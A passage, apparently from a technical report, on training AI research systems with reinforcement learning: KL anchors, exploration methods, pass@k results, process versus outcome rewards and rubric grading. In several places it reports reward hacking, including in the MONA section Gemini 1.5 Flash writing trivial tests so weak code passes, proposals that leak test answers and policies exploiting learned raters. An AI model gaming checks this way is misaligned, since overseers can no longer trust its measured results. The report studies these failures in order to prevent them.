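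The argument about accuracy holds for mathematics but not for learned rewards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that most systems trained on human preferences still used a KL penalty in 2026. Measured research results fall between these two cases. A benchmark doesn't become less accurate just because a proposal is unusual, but an unusual proposal may exploit a bug that ordinary ones wouldn't.

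The computing saved by dropping the reference model hardly matters in research, because the model only has to process each proposal, which takes almost no computing compared with a training run that tests it.

Mathematics teams can also train on far more attempts. *DAPO* generated 8,192 answers in each round, and R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million in total. A lab with 300 experimental results has less than 4% as many as *DAPO* generated in one round. With so few results, noise can push the policy a long way before later results correct it. GRPO makes this worse by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. If 16 proposals are equally good and their rewards differ only by luck, GRPO enlarges those differences to the same size as real ones.

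*Scaling Up RL* argues against removing the KL penalty when a model already reasons well, because such a model has more to lose than the base models without supervised fine-tuning that the case for removal often concerns. Its own starting model had learned from R1's answers, and it kept a small penalty. A model trained to imitate good expert choices before reinforcement learning is in a similar position.

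### Setting β for research

A lab should lower β as new results arrive, not as training steps accumulate, since a system can take thousands of steps on the same 300 experiments. The number of successes also matters. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) ran 910 small training runs under 13 settings, including a β of 1. In every setting, the number of groups containing a success predicted the outcome better than the number of problems or attempts. A hundred failed experiments in an unfamiliar direction may teach the system to avoid it, but they give little reason to loosen the anchor there.

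If the reward is a good measure of progress, the lab can follow the PAC-Bayes schedule. If improvements don't carry over to repeat runs and independent tests, the lab should hold β steady or raise it while fixing the reward. The lab also needs to recheck a learned reward as the policy changes. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times during some runs, using new human judgments of the current policy's output. On one summarization task, people preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one trained with a fixed reward model.

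The lab also needs to measure how far the policy has moved, because the same β can lead to different distances. It could use Ziegler and colleagues' controller and raise the target KL as reliable results accumulate. Aouad and colleagues' logarithmic rule would raise the target by only about 1.4 nats as the number of results grew from 300 to 1,200, ignoring constants. The lab should keep measuring the policy's distance from the original expert model, even if it moves the training reference. It should move that reference only to a policy whose gains it has reproduced, because otherwise the new reference could preserve the effects of a lucky result or an undetected bug.

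## Experiments on exploring beyond what experts would try

A weaker anchor lets a policy move away from expert choices, but training can reward a choice only after the policy has sampled it. Ordinary reinforcement learning usually narrows the range of outputs a language model samples, so a lab that wants unorthodox ideas needs another way to find them. The most promising methods reward the best of several attempts instead of the average. Most of the evidence for them comes from puzzles, mathematics and programming, where a computer can score an attempt quickly.

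### Sampling temperature

In the three-direction example, experts choose the best direction, C, 1% of the time. The chance that C appears at least once in n proposals is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 300 proposals. Writing 300 proposals takes few resources compared with running 300 experiments, so a lab could sort the proposals by direction and run at least one from each.

A developer can also raise the sampling temperature. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At a temperature of 2, the experts' probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 become their square roots, 0.775, 0.624 and 0.100, before rescaling. C's share of the total is then 6.7%, which gives it a 95% chance of appearing within 44 proposals.

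Raising the temperature makes rare options more likely, whether or not they are good. If experts would leak the test answers once in a million proposals, a temperature of 2 raises that to about once in 1,500, a far larger increase than C gets.

High temperatures also make text incoherent, because a language model writes one token at a time and the temperature applies to each. Suppose that at every step one suitable token has a probability of 99.9%, and 10,000 unsuitable tokens share the rest equally. A 200-token proposal avoids all the unsuitable tokens 82% of the time at a temperature of 1, 5% of the time at 1.2, and almost never at 2. Developers often reduce this problem by sampling only from the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 95%. But under that rule, a model choosing among the three directions at a temperature of 1 would never choose C, because A and B already account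 for 99% of the probability. It is safer to choose the direction at a high temperature and then write the proposal at a normal one.

Even coherent text may vary more in wording than in ideas. He and colleagues used entropy to measure the variety of edits in their automated research loop. Entropy is higher when a system spreads its choices more evenly. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.2 increased the entropy only from 1.18 to 1.24 nats, equivalent to an increase from 3.3 to 3.5 equally common kinds of edit. Their method, which favours neglected kinds of edit, reached 1.71 nats, or about 5.5 kinds.

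### Novelty bonuses

A novelty bonus is extra reward for choices that the system has seldom tried. The simplest version counts the number of tries, N, and adds

bonus = c/√N

where c sets the strength. With c = 0.5, the first try of an option earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.05. One disappointing result is then less likely to end an option's chances.

Suppose a lab has tried A 60 times and B 40 times, and scores C as zero until it has a result for C. At β = 0.2, the best anchored policy chooses C only 0.3% of the time, even less often than experts do. If the lab adds the bonus to all three scores, giving the untried C the full 0.5, the policy chooses C about 2.5% of the time. But the lab can add a bonus for C only if it lists C as an option. In ordinary policy training, the policy receives the bonus, like any other reward, only after it has sampled C.

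Counting how often each whole text has appeared doesn't help language models explore, because almost every proposal has new wording. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) instead counts how often each final answer to a mathematics problem has appeared, and adds a bonus proportional to the smaller of 1 and √(1/N), where N is that count. The method updates the model only on its reasoning, not on the answer, to prevent it from learning to earn the bonus by printing odd answers after ordinary reasoning. The training objective also keeps a KL penalty, so a developer can use a bonus and an anchor together.

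In research, the kind of experiment corresponds to the final answer. He and colleagues weight each candidate edit by 1 divided by the share of recently accepted edits that are of the same kind, so a kind that makes up half of them gets a weight of 2 and one that makes up 5% gets a weight of 20. To check for near-copies, they compare the meaning of each edit's description with those of the last 200 accepted edits.

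Random network distillation estimates novelty without counts or categories:

1. Create a neural network f with random weights and never train it.
2. Train a second network g to predict f's output on everything the system has tried.
3. For a new option x, add a bonus proportional to the squared difference between g(x) and f(x).

The second network predicts well on familiar inputs and badly on unfamiliar ones, so unfamiliar options get a larger bonus.

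Bonuses like these can lead a system to seek out noise. If the bonus is the squared error in predicting an experiment's result, a noisy experiment keeps earning it no matter how often the system repeats it. When results have a standard deviation of 1, the average bonus is 1 even if the predictor always predicts the true average. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after simulated agents that stop exploring to watch a screen of random images. Random network distillation avoids the problem with noisy results because its target network f always gives the same output for the same input. However, random text is always unfamiliar, so incoherent proposals can still earn a bonus.

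A better bonus depends only on uncertainty that more data would remove. We can estimate this uncertainty by training several predictors and measuring how much they disagree, since their disagreement about a noisy experiment shrinks as they learn its average result. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) uses this kind of uncertainty in a method for solving open problems.

### Whether reinforcement learning finds new solutions

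If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these to 90% and 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 25.5% to 45% because the model solves the first problem more reliably, but average pass@256 falls from 96% to 51% because it now rarely solves the second, even in 256 attempts.

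Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better on one attempt at problems in mathematics, coding and images, but their starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. Lucky guesses don't explain this, because when Yue and colleagues read the starting model's working on 25 of the hardest school problems it solved, they found at least one valid solution to 24 of them.

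They conclude that reinforcement learning made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce but did not add new ones. Raising a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's did not close the gap between the two. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 to keep the trained model close to the starting model left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

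In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) counted the questions that each model solved only after training (gains) or only before it (losses), using up to 8,192 attempts per question in mathematics and more on some puzzles. One model, trained for a long time with a KL penalty and regular reference resets, gained 48 questions and lost 175. Losses exceeded gains for all eight trained models, though for some the difference was tiny. A model that solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average has only a 63% chance of solving it in a given set of 8,192 attempts. Some of these changes are therefore due to chance, but chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses.

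Token entropy can fail to reflect the narrowing, since some of the trained models were less certain about each token on average but gave a smaller range of final answers. This may be why a weak KL penalty can slow the fall in token entropy, as in *Scaling Up RL*, without preserving the ability to solve more problems.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues compared imitation with reinforcement learning by training the same model on the same mathematics dataset each way. On one benchmark, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 40.8% of problems with one attempt at each, compared with 36.0% for the model trained by imitation. With 256 attempts, the imitation-trained model solved more, 66.9% compared with 55.2%. Yue and colleagues found that imitating a stronger model widened the range of problems a model could solve. These results support starting with imitation, although expert demonstrations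 can't supply solutions that the experts have missed.

The most detailed reply comes from Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They agree that pass@k usually falls at large k, but attribute this to training on problems the model can already solve. A small increase in p raises pass@k by that increase times

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

For k = 256, this factor is 256 when p is zero, about 20 when p is 1%, and almost zero when p is 1/8. So once a model solves a problem in one of eight samples, more training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often. On two hard benchmarks in the main experiment, increasing training from 5 to 20 passes through the training problems raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

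Chen, Zheng and colleagues also tracked problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight samples, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on the harder benchmarks. GRPO provides no training signal when every sample in a group fails, but this method gives each failure a reward of −1. This makes the sampled wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for everything else. In the three-direction example, ruling out A this way would raise C from 1% to 2.5%.

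A refined version of the method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, while GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. The gain is only three problems out of 30, and on three other benchmarks the method did little better than the starting model. These results are some evidence that training need not narrow the range of problems a model can solve, but weaker evidence that it can greatly widen that range.

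Other work supports Yue and colleagues' description of ordinary training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 samples. However, longer training modestly improved reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026) says the question is still debated. In its test of a 14-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

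The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. On a hard graph-colouring task, Wu, Xuan and colleagues' trained model succeeded 96% of the time when given one attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, but both solved every question within 2,048 attempts. A lab that can run only a few experiments would find the trained model far more useful, even if it had learned nothing strictly new. The tests used fairly small models on questions with known answers, so they are weak evidence about what larger systems can discover.

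### Why the anchored objective favours familiar answers

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective itself causes some of the narrowing, even with perfect training and unlimited samples. When two options earn the same reward, the exp(reward/β) factors in the formula for the best policy cancel, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference policy. If B and C both earned 1.0, the best policy would choose B 39 times as often as C at every β, because the experts do. Equal rewards are normal in mathematics, where every correct answer earns 1. If the rewards differ and β is very small, the best policy almost always chooses the option with the highest reward.

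A large β preserves the experts' mix of choices, so "designed to mode collapse" is too strong in that case. But the formula shows that if experts neglect an option that is only as good as their favourite, weakening the anchor can't correct this.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards. Their method, MARA, picks a threshold for good answers and finds the good answer z that the reference considers most likely. Every good answer y then gets the reward

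r(z) + β ln[p(z)/p(y)]

The added term cancels the differences in probability that the reference gives to good answers, so they all become equally likely. If B and C each have a reward of 1.0, A has a reward of 0.2 and β is 0.2, the usual objective gives B a probability of 95% and C 2%, while MARA gives each of them 49%. In experiments with language models and models that design molecules, MARA improved both quality and variety.

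MARA also removes the anchor's protection against gaming for any answer above the threshold. For example, we can keep the original rewards and add option D, which leaks the answers. If only C and D are above the threshold, MARA gives each 23%, while the usual objective at the same β gives D only 0.5%.

### Rewarding the best of several attempts

A lab looking for a discovery keeps its best result and can ignore the rest. Suppose a safe proposal always gains 0.3, while a long shot gains 1.0 with a probability of 5% and otherwise nothing. The long shot averages only 0.05, so ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximises average reward, favours the safe proposal. But the best of k independent long shots averages 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which passes 0.3 at seven attempts and reaches 0.92 at 50. Training for the average can therefore miss discoveries. Si and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement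 learning raised the average reward of research ideas but not the reward of the best idea.

*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) rewards groups of answers by their best member, using a formula that covers every possible group without listing them all. With 32 sampled answers and groups of eight, a correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 if it is the only one, and 0.035 if half the answers are correct. Under GRPO, the advantages are 5.6 and 1. A lone correct answer therefore gets about 50 times as much weight as one of 16 under the new method, compared with less than six times under GRPO.

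On logic puzzles, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached a pass@1 of 17.9%, compared with 12.9% for ordinary training, and a pass@k of 29.8%, compared with 21.3%. A further phase of ordinary training brought pass@1 to 30.8%, although the extra training may explain part of that gain. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the two methods gave nearly the same scores.

Ordinary training also caused entropy collapse, in which the model's choices become steadily more certain and it stops trying alternatives. The new method kept entropy fairly high. Rewarding entropy directly did not work as well, and the largest entropy bonus that Chen, Qin and colleagues tried made training collapse.

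Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, apply the idea to open problems. They train a 120-billion-parameter open model on a single problem while it tries to solve it, with 512 attempts in each of 50 steps, for about $500 a problem. Up to a scaling factor, the objective is

(1/κ) × ln(average of exp(κ × reward))

The score is close to the average reward when κ is near zero and approaches the maximum reward as κ grows. At κ = 1, the long shot scores 0.08, below the safe proposal's 0.3. At κ = 10, the long shot scores 0.70. The method adjusts κ for each group of attempts because a large value made early training unstable and a small one gave too little signal later.

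The method also starts new attempts from earlier solutions. It chooses among them with a formula like AlphaGo's, but scores each solution by the best result it has led to instead of the average. A count-based bonus directs some attempts to solutions the method has seldom built on.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the parts on a competition to write fast code for a graphics chip:

| Method | Best running time (microseconds) |
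|---|---|
| Best human entry | 1,371 |
| Full method | 1,203 |
| Training on average reward, reusing solutions | 1,986 |
| No training, reusing solutions | 2,061 |
| Full training objective, no reuse | 5,274 |
| Best of 25,600 attempts by the untrained model | 5,352 |

Reusing solutions made the largest difference. With reuse, training on the average reward was barely better than no training, while the new objective cut the time by about 40%. Each figure is the best result from a run, so luck may have affected the smaller differences.

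The full method also improved the best known bound on a mathematical problem posed by Paul Erdős, so reinforcement learning combined with search can go beyond existing solutions. But the competition's organizers judged that the winning code used a strategy similar to that of the best human entries and executed it better. The method kept a KL penalty towards the original model throughout, so a system can evidently surpass experts on such tasks even when training penalizes it for moving away from that model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did not test whether removing the penalty would help.

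Rewarding only a new record can make success too rare to learn from. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) compared reward rules on three tasks, scaling the scores so that 0 was the baseline and 1 was the best human result. The average score was 0.29 with a reward for beating the record, and 1.03 with a moving target at the 70th percentile of scores and small penalties for poor attempts.

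*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) found that performance on programming tasks with frequent rewards peaked after one or two training steps and then fell. Those runs used ordinary GRPO without reuse and 320 attempts instead of 25,600, so they don't show that the longer method would fail on these tasks.

Noisy results are a greater problem for research, because an objective that favours the maximum also favours luck. If the results of 64 equally good proposals have a standard deviation of 1, the best will appear about 2.3 better than it is. Averaging nine runs of each proposal reduces the error to about 0.8, but takes nine times as many experiments. Re-running only the leading proposals and basing their rewards on the new results needs fewer experiments.

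## Experiments comparing expert ratings of the work with rewards for the result

Experts can also guide training by rating a system's work. A process reward depends on the steps of a project, while an outcome reward depends on its result. A process reward may come directly from experts or from a model that predicts their ratings. It can restrict a system less than an anchor does, because experts may approve a plan they would never have proposed.

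Suppose the lab in the opening example runs all three of its proposals but mistakenly trains the newer network design on twice as much data as the baseline. Experts then judge three parts of each project.

| Project | Measured gain | Choice of idea | Comparison | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer design, twice the data | 0.05 | Approved | Rejected | Rejected |
| Deleting the standard component | 0.03 | Rejected | Approved | Approved |
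| Adjusting the learning rate | 0.00 | Approved | Approved | Approved |

The outcome reward ranks the newer design first, and a process reward that counts approved parts ranks it last. If the extra data caused all of the newer design's gain, the deletion was the best idea, but neither reward ranks the deletion first.

### Early tests on mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic problems. They counted imitation of human solutions as process-based training, because it teaches every step. For reinforcement learning they used expert iteration. People checked the reasoning behind correct answers:

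| Training | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for final answers, no imitation | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation only | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then rewards for final answers | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Imitation, then a reward model trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then a reward model trained on step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Rewarding final answers produced almost as many correct answers as imitation, but with more flawed reasoning behind them. In one case, the model wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still calculated the right number of masks. The best results came from imitation followed by reinforcement learning. However, the last two systems also used their reward models to choose among 96 answers, while the others took a majority vote. Using a reward model to choose among the imitation-only system's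 answers, without reinforcement learning, had already cut its rate of wrong answers to 14.8% and its rate of flawed reasoning behind correct answers to 4.4%.

The reward model trained on final answers judged steps surprisingly well. It agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, while the kind of label it was trained on agreed with them 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where a wrong step can help produce a highly rated result. In research, for example, an unfair comparison can do this.

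*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder competition problems and far more feedback. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a version of GPT-4. A process reward model learned to predict these labels, and scored each solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that its steps were correct. An outcome reward model learned to predict only whether the final answer was right. When each model picked one of 1,860 solutions to every test problem, the process model's choice was correct 78.2% of the time and the outcome model's 72.4%. Taking the most common answer among the solutions was correct 69.6% of the time.

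The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, using the large process model instead of people to label the solutions. Process supervision still outperformed outcome supervision at every amount of data. But they used the ratings only to select among finished solutions. Training a policy on the ratings would also reward it for steps that the rater wrongly approves, and this experiment did not test whether the policy would learn to produce them.

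### Problems with step ratings

Guo and colleagues tried process reward models while developing DeepSeek-R1, and gave three reasons for abandoning them. First, a single step was hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it was hard to tell whether a step was correct, since automatic labels were unreliable and human labelling was too slow to expand. Third, a policy would learn to exploit the learned rater, and retraining the rater took more computing and complicated the system. They still found such models useful for ranking finished answers, the use Lightman and colleagues tested.

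Later papers describe similar problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that process reward models often fail on mathematics harder than their training problems, and do worse than ordinary language models asked to criticize each step. *VeriGate* (2026) summarizes evidence that step ratings help a system learn which steps mattered, but that policies trained directly on those ratings can exploit the rater's quirks. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces learned ratings with checks a program can run, such as whether a step's output has the required type. A lab could likewise check automatically that two training runs used the same amount of data.

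It is harder to check whether an experiment was worth running. The same paper notes that when a system acts in an environment, developers must often estimate the quality of an action from its eventual outcome, which removes much of the independence that made ratings attractive. According to *PRO-Step* (2026), research on process rewards still concentrates on formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is right. Work such as *BioPRM* (2026), which trains a model to check each step of a biological protocol, is beginning to extend this research to laboratory science. Such a model could catch a mistake in a procedure, but the procedure could be correct and still test an unimportant idea.

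### Approval before the consequences are known

In a long project, an early decision can make later results look better than they are. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove the incentive for this. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes

reward now + expected later rewards

while MONA maximizes

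reward now + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must give it without seeing the action's actual consequences.

Suppose a system first chooses a test set and then trains a model that the test set will score:

| Test set | Approval | Later score | Total under ordinary training | Total for this choice under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.65 | 0.70 |
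| Representative | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.50 | 0.80 |

Ordinary training favours the easy test set even when the reward includes the overseer's approval. Under MONA, the high score that follows no longer counts towards the choice of test set, so training favours the representative one. The overseer only has to prefer the representative set, and doesn't have to recognize the easy one as cheating.

Farquhar and colleagues tested a similar case with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model wrote tests for a programming problem and received a reward if they were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the problem well. It then wrote code that had to pass those tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, so that almost trivial code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on good tests it had not seen. The MONA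 version received a lower measured reward but wrote better code, so a lab that compared only measured rewards would have chosen the worse system.

Farquhar and colleagues also found that approval could work well even when the overseer's foresight was inaccurate, but that gaming could return when approval depended on outcomes. A lab that uses this method should therefore collect ratings of a plan before anyone sees its results. MONA can't prevent gaming within one step, such as a proposal written to mislead the person approving it. If each proposal is a single decision followed by one measured result, there are no later rewards to remove, so MONA doesn't protect against a faulty measurement.

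A system trained with MONA won't learn good strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Silver and Sutton warned about this kind of limit. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought the harm those systems could do was too limited to justify losing such strategies. They intended it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

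### Research plans graded against rubrics

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained models to write research plans without running any of them. Their method had four steps:

1. A language model read a published paper and wrote down the goal its authors had faced, with a rubric of ten features that a good plan should have.
2. The model in training saw the goal, but not the paper or the rubric, and wrote several plans of up to 750 words.
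3. A frozen copy of the starting model graded each plan. A rubric item counted only if the relevant part of the plan also met seven general guidelines, such as being specific and free of overlooked flaws.
4. GRPO made the plans that satisfied more items more likely.

The frozen copy served here as a grader, not as the reference for an anchor. It could judge plans better than it could write them because it had the rubric and a summary of the source paper's solution. The machine-learning version used 6,872 goals, each from a different paper.

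To check the results, 25 machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 goals, with three experts for each goal. They preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter model's plan to the starting model's in 70% of comparisons. All three experts agreed on only 33 goals, and favoured the trained model on 31 of them. The experts also judged 84% of the rubric items necessary for a good plan.

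In 73% of comparisons, the experts expected the trained model's plans to produce better results, but nobody ran the plans to check. They preferred its plans for feasibility only 36% of the time, because the plans had become more complicated. Lower feasibility would matter to a lab that pays for every experiment.

Goel and colleagues also tested several changes to the training, using a smaller model with 4 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the plans:

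| Training | Rubric items satisfied |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.0% |
| Imitation of solutions summarized from papers | 3.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | 23.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty | 29.7% |

The poor result for imitation is weak evidence about imitating experts, because a language model wrote the summaries. They left out important details, so they satisfied only 24.1% of the items. The model trained on them picked up their style and began to miss requirements stated in the goal.

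The KL comparison is more relevant, but the penalty kept the policy close to a general-purpose model rather than one trained on expert choices. The grader was also questionable, because in the study with experts, Claude Sonnet 4's overall preference between two plans matched the expert majority only 50% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5. Goel and colleagues did read some of the plans and found that plans from the model trained without the penalty had more specific details and fewer unsupported claims.

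The main runs used no KL penalty, and over-optimization appeared after about 120 steps. The frozen grader's scores kept rising, but Claude's stopped improving on some guidelines. On cost and effort, the frozen grader's scores rose while Claude's fell. Later plans included superfluous details that may have inflated the frozen grader's scores. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100. Stopping early limited over-optimization, as an anchor might otherwise have done in the manner of the experiments by Gao and colleagues, but it depended on a stronger grader outside the training loop.

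Rubrics can also favor the method a paper used over better alternatives. One goal asked for a way to improve the instructions that language models read before using software tools. Its rubric required trial and error, which the goal had not mentioned but the paper had presumably used. A plan that solved the problem another way would lose credit for that item, even if it worked better.

### Whether models can supply the ratings

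A lab would need many ratings for training, so it would want a model to provide most of them. Baig and colleagues tested whether models could predict experts' preferences between AI safety proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Before discussion, two researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time. After discussion, and counting only judgments made with strong confidence, agreement rose to 68%. The test used 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

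The estimate of 77% human agreement therefore applies to fairly clear cases. It also comes from comparing scores by different people who may each have seen only one of the two proposals. Baig and colleagues estimated 83% agreement when they used only the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals.

The best of the models tested in August 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts on 60% of pairs, and nearly all the others were close to chance. With so few pairs, each figure is uncertain by about 10 percentage points. Fable 5 matched the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs that answered different questions, which implies only about a quarter of the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Models often favoured the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy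 on those pairs by 17 points. A lab choosing how to tackle one problem has to make this kind of comparison, but 18 pairs are too few to show how large the weakness is.

Disagreement among experts also limits what a model can learn from them. If each pair has a right answer and researchers make independent errors, 53% agreement means each is right about 62% of the time. A majority of five would then be right about 72% of the time. But voting doesn't remove errors the experts share, and the majority votes in Wen and colleagues' study were no better than chance.

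Agreeing with experts is also a different skill from choosing experiments that work. When Jaffe and Sherburn scored research by its results, the best model did as well as the best experts. The two studies used different models and fields, and Jaffe and Sherburn's models could learn from each experiment before choosing the next, so the contrast doesn't prove that the expert labels are wrong. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 1,099 machine-learning proposals, but its labels also come from people, as peer reviewers' scores for soundness.

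### Dividing the weight between ratings and results

Uesato and colleagues suggest using outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure exists, and process feedback otherwise. Most research falls between these cases, because a lab can measure a gain but can't be sure what caused it.

The obvious way to combine the two rewards is to add them. Each project in the opening table would then receive its measured gain plus w times the share of its parts that experts approved. The deletion, which was the best idea, ranks first only if w is between 0.06 and 0.09. With a smaller w the unfair comparison ranks first, and with a larger w the learning-rate change does. The lab could not know this range in advance.

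A better arrangement is to have experts judge only the comparison and the conclusion, and to reward a project with its measured gain only if they approve both. The newer design and the learning-rate change would then earn nothing and the deletion would earn 0.03, so the deletion would rank first without anyone having to choose a weight. This arrangement uses expert judgment where it is probably most reliable, on whether an experiment was fair, and uses the results to judge whether the idea was good. It would fail if experts treated unfamiliar methods as unfair. None of these studies tested this arrangement on research.

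Before an experiment, a lab must use ratings or predictions to decide what to run, but it should give them less weight as results arrive. If a rating and a single run are equally accurate and their errors are independent, each should get half the weight in estimating an idea's true gain. After nine such runs, the rating should get a tenth. The rating therefore keeps much of its weight for a clinical trial that a hospital can run only once, but soon loses almost all of it for a program change that takes seconds to test.

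In projects with many steps, MONA-style approval is most useful for decisions that affect how the lab will measure success, such as which test set to use or whether the system may edit the scoring code. Good ideas seldom require the system to control its own scoring, so the lab loses little by restricting it there. If those restrictions work, the lab can use a weaker anchor on what the system chooses to investigate.

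## Models trained on researchers' recorded choices and preferences

A lab can also train a model on what researchers chose, cited or preferred. The resulting model is a candidate for the reference policy in the combined recipe. Three projects from 2026 trained models on such records and used reinforcement learning, but none rewarded a measured result. They show how closely a model can learn to match researchers' judgment, but not whether it can choose better than the researchers do.

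### Predicting a team's next decision

Gong and colleagues built their dataset, ResearchTrails, from the code histories of 599 projects. A language model grouped small code changes into decisions, such as replacing a loss function or adding a baseline, and the software rejected any decision that the model couldn't support with exact lines of code. Of the 13,271 decisions, 51% changed how a team tested its method, 39% changed the method itself and 9% varied its settings or components.

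They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 375 examples, the second, third and fourth decisions from each of 125 projects. A judge model compared each proposal with what the team did next. It awarded up to two points for acting on the same part of the project and up to two for doing the same thing to it.

| Stage | Judge used in training | Separate judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.03 | 1.22 |
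| After imitation | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| After reinforcement learning | 1.51 | 1.64 |

Reinforcement learning produced about the same gain under the separate judge, so the model was not just exploiting quirks of the first judge. But the final score is low. When Gong and colleagues had another model write deliberate near misses, which acted on a related part of the project in a related way, the first judge gave them 2.39 on average.

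During imitation, the model's proposals were best after three passes through the data, but the probability it gave to held-out decisions kept rising. A lab that relied on held-out predictions, the easy check suggested by Kang and colleagues' results, would therefore have trained for longer without getting better proposals. Gong and colleagues started reinforcement learning only from the third pass, so they didn't test whether starting later would have given a better or worse final result.

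Gong and colleagues set β at 0.04, the value Shao and colleagues used for mathematics, but the anchor was weaker here because rewards ran from 0 to 4. They also added the K3 estimate to the loss, which in theory gives a reversed KL penalty. With these settings, if one decision scored a full point more than every alternative, the best policy would choose it at least 96% of the time, even if the imitation model almost never did. So the reward did more than the anchor to favour human choices. Gong and colleagues didn't compare different values of β or try reinforcement learning without imitation.

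### What a reward for resemblance teaches

One of the projects shows why this reward can't give a model extra credit for making a better choice than the researchers did. The team wanted a smooth replacement for a standard component of neural networks. They tried one formula on 6 September 2024, switched to a second on 10 September, and on 25 November switched to a third, which they kept. On 10 September, a model would have earned full marks for proposing either the second formula or the third, because the judge's score doesn't depend on such details. A model that proposed a more useful experiment instead would have lost marks.

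Teams later replaced or abandoned nearly a quarter of the recorded decisions. ResearchTrails labels these decisions, but the reward doesn't use the labels. A lab could give these decisions less weight during imitation, though this would also penalize sensible experiments that happened to fail. Good projects that nobody started are missing from all research archives, so they can't be labeled.

Another of Gong and colleagues' experiments suggests what the records mainly teach. They had a model write a guide to predicting decisions from 19 projects, then gave the guide to a different, untrained model:

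| Source of the guide | Average score |
|---|---|
| No guide | 1.33 |
| Finished papers | 1.33 |
| Decisions in shuffled order | 1.35 |
| Decisions in their real order | 1.62 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the order of the decisions. According to the guide, the most reliable pattern is that a project with data but no measure of success will define one next. When no rule clearly applies, the guide recommends predicting a small extension or replacement of whatever the team changed last. This advice is good for predicting a typical project, but it is little help in judging which projects are worth doing. An anchor built from these records would probably do more to help a system work in a sensible order than to help it choose a problem.

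### Learning from citations

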